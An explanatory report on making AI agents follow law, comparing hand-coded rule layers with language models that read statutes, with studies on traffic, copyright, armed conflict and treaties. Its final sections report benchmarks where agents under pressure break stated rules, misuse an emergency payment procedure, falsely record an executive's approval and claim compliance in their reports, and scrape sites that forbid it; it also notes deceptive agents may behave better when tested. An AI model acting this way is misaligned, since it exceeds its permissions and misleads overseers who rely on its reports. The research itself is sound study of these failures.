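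In one of the article's imagined cases, a president secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill a senator. The agents find his travel plans, take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Law-following agents would have refused the order. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for their proposal is strongest in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from being sued afterwards. They are unsure when the law should require law-following agents elsewhere.

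They are also unsure which laws an agent should have to follow. They give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and they note that refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking. Crossing a white line on an empty road is presumably closer to jaywalking. They would not require perfect obedience either, because it can be hard to predict how a law applies and they think legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

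A developer who builds such an agent has to decide how readily it refuses, because an agent is of little use if it refuses too much and helps people do harm if it refuses too little. The problem came up in August 2025 at a workshop in Cambridge, where more than forty scholars discussed the proposal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the arguments without claiming a consensus. The refusals might themselves be unlawful, for example if an agent learned that men commit more violent crime than women and refused a man's request that it would grant to a woman. A lawyer could spot such a condition by reading a written rule layer, but would have to test a model to discover it.

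Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey wrote in 2019 that if a court ordered a robot not to take race into account, someone would have to translate the order into code. O'Keefe and colleagues quote them as an example of the earlier view that law has to be hard-coded. A language model can take the order as the court wrote it, which makes the assumption about translation outdated, but there are still other reasons to write a rule down beforehand, such as wanting to know what the software will do.

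### The argument and its premises

The case for having agents read the law can be set out in four steps.

1. Legislatures and courts express the law in natural language.
2. Language models can now read that language and reason about it.
3. A model that reads can cover far more law than programmers can translate into code.
4. Developers should therefore align agents to the law directly.

**Law in natural language.** Statutes and judgments often leave the answer uncertain, as paragraph 9 does with "necessary". Careful readers may also interpret the same text by different methods. One might keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, while another asks what the solid line is for and is more willing to cross it when the road is empty. According to Lawfare's proceedings, somebody has to choose a method for the agent, which will then apply it on a large scale. The laws of war are harder still. They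 prohibit attacks that cause civilian harm out of proportion to their military advantage, but at the workshop Scott Sullivan cited the German position that no abstract calculation of that advantage is possible.

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would decide than simply to trust its own judgement, because it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. American federal courts already do something similar when they have to apply state law on a point that the state's courts have not settled. The agent would have to leave improper influences out of its prediction, so it could not treat an act as lawful because it expected to bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

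But software needs past judgments to learn to predict how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that many rules binding the government are unlikely ever to come before a court. There may also be no useful judgment on a minor traffic rule. Where judgments are published, they are imperfect data. Katie Atkinson, a computer scientist, told the workshop that judges often deliberately leave out part of the reasoning behind a decision.

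Predicting ordinary people's judgements may be easier. A study by Yonathan Arbel, described in the proceedings, examined how language models judge whether conduct is reasonable. When human jurors decide whether someone was negligent in failing to take a precaution, they give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, contrary to what most legal scholars recommend. The models did the same. This suggests a model could reproduce a typical juror's view of how long it is reasonable to wait behind a van, though a court might still hold that the typical view is wrong.

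Evidence that AI models can read and interpret the law has grown quickly. In 2022 GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, and in spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades. O'Keefe and colleagues relied on the rate of improvement, which has been reasonable so far, and never claimed that the models of early 2025 were good enough.

But a model that can read a law will not necessarily obey it, and a good understanding of fraud law would help an agent commit fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues agree, and argue that agents will not follow the law by default. Developers do not yet know how to make a model reliably do what its principal intends. Even if they did, a model working for a criminal would reliably help commit crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues propose testing agents before deployment in high-stakes roles and allowing only those that reach a minimum score. Somebody would first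 have to develop a test that regulators could trust, and an agent capable of deception might behave better during the test than in use.

A planner that reads the law must both understand it and tend to follow it, and passing an exam is evidence only of understanding. The most important difference from a fixed rule layer is that the layer does not depend on the planner's tendency to follow the law.

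Software that reads the law itself can clearly cover more of it than a fixed rule layer can. The Queensland researchers encoded the overtaking rules by hand, but no team could do the same for all of criminal, contract and data protection law, whereas a model can read the statutes as written.

An agent that can read every country's law still has to determine which country's law applies. An agent in London that buys customer data from a company in Texas for a client in France might find that one country requires it to keep a record and another requires it to delete the same record. O'Keefe and colleagues end with ten open questions, and none of them is how to choose between legal systems. Their comparison with federal courts does not help either, because such a court knows which state's law it has to predict. Lawyers have rules for choosing the applicable law, and an agent could read those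 too, but each country has its own version. Jurisdiction also limits testing. Neel Guha, who studies how well models perform legal tasks, told the workshop that many evaluations are inherently tied to a jurisdiction, so a good score on American law is weak evidence of how well a model would handle French law.

Wide coverage brings a different problem if the agent obeys everything it reads. Legislatures write some rules expecting that people will occasionally break them and that the police will often overlook it. In a workshop talk on automated enforcement, Jakob Merane gave the example of a speed camera that Zurich scrapped after it brought in millions in fines. Agents that never broke a rule would have a similar effect, which is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience.

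Laws written for people may not cover what software can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of large numbers of agents learning to overcome the mechanisms that prevent people from manipulating financial markets. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that new laws for agents will probably be necessary. For the many existing offences that require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false, they suggest that an agent could avoid the outward act altogether, for example by never making a misleading statement to obtain someone's property.

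The three premises show at most that aligning agents to law is feasible. To show that it is desirable, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate source of constraints than the values of an AI company. They cite the dispute in early 2024 over Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 after Google had tried to make its images more varied. Many people concluded that Google was imposing its own politics. Laws, by contrast, come from elected legislatures, courts can review them, and disagreements about their meaning can be resolved through recognised procedures, which ethics lacks.

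One objection is that some laws are unjust. An agent that followed the law in the United States in 1850 would have helped return people who had escaped slavery. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the law's legitimacy is imperfect but greater than that of any other single source, and that an agent could also have moral constraints or reason morally. This leaves open what the agent should do when its morality and the law conflict. Their reply is also explicitly about republics, so it gives no reason to want agents that obey the laws of a dictatorship, where henchmen and law-following agents might behave much the same.

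The appeal to legitimacy also assumes that people make the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that AI agents will produce and enforce law as well as follow it. If agents draft statutes, an agent's obedience to those statutes is weaker evidence of human control.

### Whose interpretation counts

When a person misreads a law, the mistake usually affects a few cases. If every law-following agent in the United States deferred to the courts, a single district judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Inside government, the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, and an agent in a federal department might consider one of them wrong and refuse to act on it. O'Keefe and colleagues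 also leave open whether a statute could require agents to refuse in such cases.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that states make commitments to each other by designing their AI agents to carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a treaty. Agreements on advanced AI might require intrusive monitoring that governments dislike, and states or their agents could exploit loopholes. If a state's agents refuse to breach a treaty, the other parties have less need to rely on that state's good faith.

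The strength of the commitment depends on who interprets the treaty. Two states might agree not to use AI agents against each other's civilian infrastructure. One of them could then instruct an agent to disable a port that serves both merchant ships and the navy. If the agent's developers, who work for that state, trained it to classify such ports as military, it will carry out the instruction, and its owner can claim that the agent followed the treaty. The other state's agents may have learned to classify the same port as civilian.

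Predicting a court's decision is less useful in international law than in domestic law, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have consented. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides common rules of interpretation, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, but those rules could probably support both readings of the port.

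The two states could instead set up a joint commission to decide whether a port of this kind is civilian, and put its decisions in the instructions of both sides' agents. Each state would then have to let the other check that its agents contain those instructions, which would bring back some of the monitoring the proposal was meant to reduce. The encoding of the disputed words would also be static, because the commission would have fixed their meaning before use.

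## Vague terms, exceptions and changes in the law

A joint commission could decide in advance whether a particular port is civilian. The makers of a fixed rule layer have to decide in advance what every word in their rules covers, without knowing the cases that will arise and without a commission's authority to settle them. How far they can do this without changing the law depends partly on which words the rules use.

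### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example of a vague rule in a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller. The rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. It plainly excludes an ordinary car, but whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates and toy cars is unclear from the wording alone. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons for this kind of uncertainty, which he called open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want. For example, nobody has had to choose between the quiet of the park and a child's enjoyment until a child arrives with an electric toy car.

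Fuller thought that even apparently clear cases depend on the purpose of the rule. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and local people want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but Decision Science News gives the argument that it falls outside the rule because it poses no risk comparable to that of traffic. Later writers added variations, including an ambulance.

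Hart's and Fuller's examples pose different problems for a programmer. A developer can decide one by one whether bicycles and roller skates count as vehicles. The exception for the memorial is not in the rule's text, so a developer who encoded every word correctly would still exclude the truck. Defeasible logic makes it easy to add an exception, but only after someone has thought of it.

Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 30 mph is a rule, because the legislature fixes its content before anybody drives. "Reasonable care" is a standard, because the legislature states the aim and a court decides afterwards what that aim required on the facts of the case.

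Static encoding turns a standard into a rule. The half-minute test for "necessary" lets the car cross just before the van leaves, and it also makes the car wait behind a van that has obviously broken down. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Developers can reduce both by adding conditions, but to remove them altogether they would have to foresee every case that a court might decide.

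### How far each word can be fixed

The words of the solid-line rule range from a plain number to something close to a pure standard.

| Words or feature | What developers can fix beforehand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph or less | The whole legal test | Only the accuracy of the measurement |
| Solid line nearer the car | Nearly the whole test | Worn, covered or badly painted lines |
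| Pedal cycle | Ordinary bicycles | Unusual machines, unless other legislation classifies them |
| Stationary | A speed of zero for a set time | Queues, and vehicles about to move off |
| Safe | Minimum distances and closing speeds | How much risk is acceptable, and to whom |
| Necessary | A gap too narrow for the car | How long a wait a driver must put up with |
| Circumstances outside the driver's control | A few examples, such as a fallen tree | Whatever nobody thought to list |

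The last row of the table is one of the eight purposes in paragraph 9, so a developer can encode all eight and still not have all the exceptions.

More work would help define some terms more than others. For "safe", developers can borrow traffic researchers' methods for calculating distances, as the Queensland team did. Better sensors would also help with "stationary". No sensor can measure how long a driver ought to wait, because that depends on how to balance the driver's time against other people's risk.

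### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Speeding is a strict-liability offence, according to a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, so drivers who exceed the limit are liable whatever their reasons. The rule therefore seems easy for a program to apply, since it would only need to compare the car's speed with the limit.

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013) by asking 52 programmers to write software that would issue mock speeding tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the set-up. The programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. They received speeds recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and realistic speed limits that the researchers had compiled by hand. One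 group had to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed for accuracy. The researchers also explained the specification aloud.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programs issued different numbers of speeding tickets even though all the programmers had exact speeds and limits. Students who had coded the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since officers usually tolerate an excess of 5 to 10 mph. Shay and colleagues attributed the variation to legal choices the programmers had to make, such as whether to penalise every excess or follow the intent of the law and overlook small ones.

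The programmers also had to decide what counts as one offence. Suppose a car travels at 32 mph in a 30 mph zone for a minute, and a sensor records its speed every second. Three programs could all compare the speed with the limit correctly and still issue different numbers of tickets. One that treats each reading as an offence issues sixty, one that joins consecutive readings issues one, and one with a 5 mph tolerance issues none.

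Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) write in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light changes. They point out that the makers of an automated system have to decide on every such allowance beforehand.

A driverless car has an easier task than these programs, because it only has to keep to the limit. If it never exceeds 30 mph, it doesn't matter whether a minute at 32 mph is one offence or sixty. The programmers were also students of computing, not law. The experiment is better evidence about who should make such choices. Shay and colleagues warned against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors, because details that look minor can require a decision by someone with authority to make rules, which a car manufacturer doesn't have. They also thought that a careful specification and rigorous testing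 could narrow the differences. The researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she agreed only on condition that she could build in a secret exception for herself.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Lawyers also encode the same text differently. For *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues recruited three legally trained research assistants to translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into defeasible deontic logic. The assistants used Turnip, the program from the Queensland study. In the first week they worked on four exceptions for "fair dealing" with copyright material, which cover research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Each assistant had up to seven and a half hours and could not communicate with the others.

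In the second week they encoded three sections on what copyright protects and how people infringe it. This time they first met for two hours and agreed on a shared list of atoms, then worked alone again.

Witt and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of atoms or rules that two coders shared by the average number the two had written. They calculated it once for the files as submitted and again after standardising capitals and tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run. The figures are averages over the three pairs of coders.

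| | Week 1, no agreed atoms | Week 2, agreed atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Much of the disagreement in the first week was about spelling and naming, since the clean-up alone raised the similarity of atoms from about 4% to about 40%. Agreeing on vocabulary also appears to have helped considerably. Even with both, the coders had fewer than 40% of their rules in common.

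The numbers come from only three coders, who encoded different sections in the second week than in the first, so differences between the sections may account for part of the improvement. The measure also counts some rules as different when they have the same effect. For example, two coders wrote different but valid versions of a right that does not extend to computer programs. One wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions, and the other wrote a general rule and a stronger exception.

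Other differences affected the legal meaning of the code. One coder turned "research or study" into a single atom, and another divided the same subject into eight. An Australian court had considered research and study separately in a 1990 case, so Witt and colleagues think the single atom risks departing from the law. Another provision lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use for research is fair. One coder recorded these as plain facts instead of duties. Only one of the three encodings that Witt and colleagues print includes how substantial the copied part was.

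Coders can agree on a reading of the law that is wrong, so Witt and colleagues add a second stage, "legal alignment", in which the team checks the code against the statute's text, context and purpose, and against decided cases. This catches errors that don't stop the program from running normally. For example, the Act lists three matters that a court must consider when deciding whether someone authorised an infringement, but it introduces them with "include", so other matters may also count. Code that considers only those three applies the law too narrowly.

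The check cannot make a vague term precise. Legislators sometimes choose vague words deliberately, so that a statute still applies when technology changes or courts can apply it to new situations. When the coders found terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment", they marked the atom with an asterisk and noted that a person would have to interpret it. This is sensible for software that advises a lawyer. Autonomous software runs without a person to interpret the term, so its makers must replace the term with a test, let the software interpret it, or have the software refuse to act whenever the term matters.

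### Proportionality in armed conflict

The laws of war contain a standard that is much harder to apply than "necessary". An attacker must forecast both the harm an attack will do to civilians and the military advantage it will bring, and may not attack if the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. There is no agreed way to compare a destroyed bridge with the lives of the people living beside it, and the law gives no figure for "excessive".

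In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, Ashley Deeks (2020), a law professor at the University of Virginia, proposes a process in which lawyers, rather than software, make the final judgement. Lawyers first identify the applicable law and the facts that matter under it. Programmers then train an algorithm on those facts, and lawyers interpret its predictions in the light of the law.

Her summary in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a person poses an imperative threat to security. The algorithm could use the person's age, past detentions, known hostile actions and links with armed groups. It would return a prediction with a confidence level, and a military lawyer would decide whether the person met the legal test.

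Deeks would therefore put mostly evidence into code. She thinks abstract legal concepts are very difficult to translate directly, and she wants lawyers to remain in the process at least until "hyperwar" arrives. This is a plausible way to help a commander, but it relies on a person to interpret vague terms, and autonomous software operates without one.

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, go further. Their position paper for the 2022 COINE workshop, a meeting on norms and institutions in systems of software agents, outlines a targeting system that would perform the legal tests itself. For each possible attack, it calculates the expected incidental harm to civilians (IH) and the expected military advantage (MA). The proportionality test is one line:

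```
an attack is legal if  IH / MA ≤ p,  and otherwise illegal
```

Here p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage. A second formula represents the duty to minimise civilian harm by selecting the option with the lowest ratio. A third applies when several targets offer a similar advantage, and selects the one that would cause the least harm. Separate filters remove attacks that would breach a weapons treaty or fail to meet the commander's goals.

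Whether an attack is legal depends on the value of p. In an invented example, a daytime attack has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 4, a ratio of 0.4, and a night attack has an advantage of 6 and a harm of 3, a ratio of 0.5. If p is 0.3, both are illegal. If p is 0.45, only the daytime attack is legal, although it harms more civilians. If p is 0.6, both are legal, and the second formula still selects the daytime attack. Kwik and colleagues use p to represent the ratio above which harm is "excessive", but they don't give it a value.

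The second formula is also an interpretation. Kwik and colleagues take the duty from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that requires attackers to minimise civilian harm as far as feasible. A commander who compared harm alone would choose the night attack. Kwik and colleagues argue that commanders may reject a precaution as infeasible if it sacrifices too much military advantage. That is a reasonable view of the law, but dividing one number by the other is only one way to express it.

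To produce the numbers for harm and advantage, human annotators would score possible results by how far they satisfied values such as the life of civilians, and a machine-learning model would learn to predict the scores. Anyone could inspect the formulas, but the relative weight of a bridge and a life would depend on the annotators' scores and on a model that is hard to inspect. Kwik and colleagues accept this because the law leaves such assessments to a commander's qualitative judgement.

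They also leave out the technical details, the verification of the system, and a method for distinguishing combatants from civilians, which they concede may still be very difficult. They say they want to show that the task is possible from a programming perspective. They show that a computer can make the comparison once it has the numbers, but much of the legal disagreement about proportionality is over what those numbers should be.

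### Room to contest a meaning

Even an encoding that matched the courts' current view could be criticised for limiting people's ability to dispute what a rule means. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter for the COHUBICOL research project on computational law, distinguishes legality from legalism. Under legalism, laws are commands and citizens are to obey them. Legality also requires procedures through which people can dispute what a rule ought to mean in their circumstances. Law written in ordinary language leaves room for such disputes because someone has to interpret it to apply it, whereas self-executing code takes effect without that step.

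Diver thinks some ways of encoding law could strengthen legal protection, for example by making legislation easier to search. He becomes more concerned as code moves from helping people draft laws towards enforcing those laws automatically.

In the van example, a human driver who thinks it necessary to cross the line can do so, and if the police prosecute her, she can defend her decision in court. A passenger in a driverless car that always waits half a minute has no such option. If every car on the road applied the same test, courts would lose the chance to decide whether twenty seconds was long enough. Hartzog raised a similar concern when he presented the speed-limit experiment, where, according to Robohub, he regarded perfect prevention as even more problematic than perfect enforcement.

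People can at least challenge enforcement afterwards. Witt and colleagues describe Australia's "robodebt" system, which matched data automatically to flag welfare recipients as overpaid. Because of legal errors in the system, the government raised hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The recipients could sue because the government had demanded money from them, whereas a passenger who has waited ten seconds too long behind a van has nothing to sue over.

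The usual reply is that encoding can make a rule easier to contest. If a manufacturer publishes its half-minute test, a lawyer or a cycling group can challenge the figure before any car uses it, whereas nobody can examine a driver's idea of "necessary" before she acts on it. Witt and colleagues kept their code in a shared repository, and they note that a central repository helps users see and evaluate how the coders interpreted the statute. Shay and colleagues likewise wanted the code of enforcement systems to be open to examination. Deeks expects that work on military algorithms may push officials to agree on interpretations they have so far left unstated.

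However, companies will not necessarily publish their rules. At the conference where Hartzog spoke, the law professor Harry Surden pointed out that TurboTax, a program for preparing American tax returns, contains many judgements about tax law that the tax authority accepts more or less without question. A carmaker may also have commercial reasons to keep its rules secret. Even if it publishes them, a critic who can show that half a minute is too long still needs a court or regulator with the power to make the company change it.

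The reply is stronger when the alternative is a language model in the car. Diver objects to software that acts before anyone can dispute the rule, and a model that interprets "necessary" at the kerb does that too. The published test is easier to challenge than the model, because critics can read the statute and the guidance the model was given but cannot know in advance how it will apply the word.

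### Amendments, judgments and borders

An amendment is usually the easiest change to encode, because the legislature publishes the new wording. If the government raised the speed in the exception for cyclists from 10 to 15 mph, developers would change one number, test the rule and send the new version to the fleet. In a large encoding, they might have trouble finding everything the amendment affects, but this is easier if the code follows the order of the statute. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) presents M++, a language for the French tax code that mirrors the legislation section by section and clause by clause.

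Section 10 of the Australian Copyright Act defines terms that most of the Act's other sections use, so an amendment there can change the effect of rules whose own wording stays the same. Witt and colleagues found it useful to map the links between sections, and between the Act and other statutes. A developer can use such a map to see which rules to check again after an amendment.

A court can change the accepted meaning of a rule without changing its text, so a company that monitors only the official text will miss the change. Suppose a driver waits behind a van for forty seconds and then crosses the solid line, and a court convicts him because he could see the van's driver getting back into her cab. The fixed tests would have allowed the crossing. The developers could raise the waiting time to a minute, which would give the right result on these facts but would not capture the court's reason.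 To encode that reason, they would need a new atom for a driver who is about to leave, and perception software that can recognise such a driver.

The convicted driver may appeal, and a higher court may restore the earlier reading, so the developers have to decide which interpretation to use in the meantime. In common-law countries, a judgment also generally applies to earlier conduct, so the fleet's past crossings could turn out to have been unlawful even though every car followed the version that the company's lawyers had approved.

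Developers cannot always ask a court in advance whether they have encoded a law correctly. Witt and colleagues explain that Australia's federal courts can decide a matter only if it involves some immediate right, duty or liability, so they cannot advise a programmer on a proposed encoding. Until a dispute arises, the encoding remains the programmer's interpretation.

When a self-driving car crosses a border, many rules may change at once. Developers can easily replace one speed limit with another, but the same road marking may have different exceptions. If the next country allows drivers to cross a solid line only in an emergency, developers must remove the permission to cross it to pass a stationary van. Even rules with the same wording may need different code in two countries, because their courts interpret statutes differently. Witt and colleagues say that the technical part of their method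 can transfer to other countries, while the legal alignment depends on local principles of interpretation. A company can therefore reuse its logic and tools abroad, but it has to repeat the legal work in each country.

A fixed layer can at least detect a border, because the car can compare its position with the area its rules cover and stop before leaving it. The car gets no comparable warning when it meets a case inside that area that its developers never considered.

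## How consistently language models interpret and obey legal rules

A car that interprets the law with a language model would still get an answer in a case its developers never considered. They can rely on that answer only if the model can do three things. At the solid line, it has to reach a defensible reading of "necessary". It has to reach the same reading when the next car comes up behind the same van. If that reading requires the car to wait, the model has to make it wait, even though its task is to get the passenger to her destination.

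The case for law-following AI depends on models interpreting legal rules correctly, doing so consistently, and obeying them. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and success at one is weak evidence of the others. A model that gave the same answer to every question would be perfectly consistent but often wrong, and an agent can quote a rule correctly and then break it.

### Reaching a defensible reading

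The most direct test is to ask a model legal questions and grade its answers against criteria set by experts. *PLawBench* (2026) does this with 850 questions from 13 kinds of practical situation, graded on about 12,500 marking points. Its developers conclude that current models struggle with legal knowledge and reasoning.

Such marking works only where the experts agree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by the Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to essay questions from the Thai bar exam. Where the regulation prescribed how to mark, all 29 graders largely agreed, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On points the regulation didn't cover, such as whether a missing citation puts an answer in a lower band or only lowers its mark within the band, the examiners split two to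 one between two coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's reading.

Developers who choose a model because it agrees with a panel of experts will tend to get one that interprets the law as most of those experts do. If they put that model in a fleet of cars, every car will apply the majority's interpretation even where the law is unsettled, without anyone having decided that it should.

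Models agree much less about broad principles. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude, one of which requires responses to "minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was more than 85%.

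A single dissenter is enough to count in those figures, so He and colleagues also measured how evenly the judgements divided. With two possible answers, their measure is:

```
D  =  − p log₂ p  −  (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)
```

Here p is the share of interpreters who think the response complies. D is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. Among five judges, D is 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

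He and colleagues then tried two remedies from legal practice. One was to tell the models how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 instructions, including a narrow one that keeps to the words of the rule, a broad one that follows its purpose, and ten based on the maxims that courts use to read statutes. They tested these on the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though not for every rule. If a developer does not choose a method of interpretation, the method will therefore depend on the model and the rule.

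The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model acted as 12 interpreters, each with a different instruction, while a smaller model repeatedly reworded the rule to reduce their disagreement. The table gives the average D over 5,000 conversations that were not used in the rewriting.

| Rule, in brief | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
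| Respect privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An average of 0.413 is about what would result if one of the 12 dissented in every conversation, so the revisions removed most of a moderate disagreement. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for these five revisions most of them saw no substantial shift in meaning. But the revision in the first row does change the meaning substantially, because it replaces a duty with a prohibition. In a statute, that change would amend the law. The original requires a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only forbids promoting or condoning it. A response that never mentions torture satisfies the revision but arguably not the original.

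He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgements may still depart from what the rule-maker intended. Rewriting a rule until every model agrees on how to apply it also comes close to static encoding.

### Reaching the same reading again

Language models seem to have little trouble with clear cases. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), which concerns the law of Canada and Quebec, includes a test in which an agent scored three texts for compliance five times each. The lawful text scored between 0.88 and 0.95, and the two unlawful ones never scored above 0.05. The sample was very small, however, and none of the texts was borderline.

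*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) is an older study, but it is the largest test on hard cases. It used 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case, changing the names and including the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then asked other models which party should win. Each model answered each question 20 times, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, set to zero. The researchers called a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

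Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. o1, whose temperature users cannot change, was tested on 50 of the questions and was unstable on 14. Developers have replaced all of these models, so the rates are out of date, but newer models may still differ in which questions make them unstable. Only 24 questions made all three of the main models unstable, so a developer could not have found one model's risky questions by testing another. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave the same arguments.

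Inconsistent answers are tolerable in a tool for lawyers, who can read the argument and decide for themselves. But in a fleet of cars, if the model outputs "wait" in 14 of 20 runs on identical facts, 6 in 20 cars would cross the line. Human drivers differ in the same way, but each is responsible for her own decision.

A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and 14 open models on 138 disputes about insurance contracts. In one, a contractor insured for "landscaping" installs a trampoline in a family's garden. The researchers asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding a "not" or swapping the order of the options. Slight changes could lead to very different conclusions. The models' answers were also at best moderately correlated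 with those of 1,338 American English speakers who had judged similar questions.

Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a dispute could exploit this by choosing how the question is worded. The makers of a driverless car would always have this opportunity, because they write the question that the car's model answers. "Is it necessary to cross?" and "Can the car reasonably wait?" describe the same choice for the car behind the van. A company that wanted shorter journeys could test both and use whichever produced more crossings.

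### Acting on the reading when the task rewards a breach

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent can finish its task only by breaking a rule. The organisations and their rules are invented, but some of the rules have an obvious legal basis, such as those protecting mailboxes that a company must keep for a lawsuit or the records of people who have withdrawn from a medical study.

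Twelve open models worked through two versions of each scenario, one with the rule stated in the user's instruction and one with the rule in an internal document that the task pointed to. The researchers ran each version with and without pressure to finish. In the runs with pressure, the instruction told the agent not to stop until the work was done, and an automatic message sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. The message made clear that it did not come from the user. The table gives the average share of runs in which the agents broke the rule.

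| Where the rule was | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The averages combine two very different groups of models. Without pressure, six broke the rule in the document in 50% to 66% of runs, and the other six did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. Under pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The GLM 5.3 rate is based on two breaches in 194 runs, too few to estimate its true rate precisely.

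In 98.3% of the breaches of a document rule under pressure, the rule's text had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. Lee and colleagues also had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review a sample of runs. In 87 of 98 such breaches, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before it acted. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule.

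One scenario involved a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The agent tried to sign in the name of an authorised colleague, and the payment tool rejected the attempt. The agent then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automatic message, it noted that the emergency procedure was only for payments that a bank had returned, but used it to pay anyway. When the user had stated the same rule in the instruction, the same model obeyed it through all six messages.

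In 60 of the 178 breaches in the sample, the agent then claimed in its final report that it had complied. One agent falsely noted on a regulatory return that the chief financial officer had approved it by email, and repeated this as fact in its report. An organisation that audited its agents by reading their reports would have missed these cases.

In another test, breaches came more from misreading the rules. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six agents to scrape, or automatically copy, the landing pages of 1,626 popular websites that forbid scraping. A site can forbid it in its terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may fetch. Given only the request, five agents scraped almost every site, while Grok 4.20 did not scrape 11%. When the researchers added links to both documents, GPT-5.2 opened the terms for 82.8% of the sites and robots.txt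 for all of them, but still scraped 85.8%.

Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 breaches, and the agent gave a reason for 535 of them. In 69.7% of those 535, the agent had concluded that robots.txt allowed scraping and had disregarded the site's terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permission. The first mistake matters because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites forbid scraping only in their terms. These look more like failures of interpretation than disobedience, although the agents gave no reason for over half of all the breaches, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

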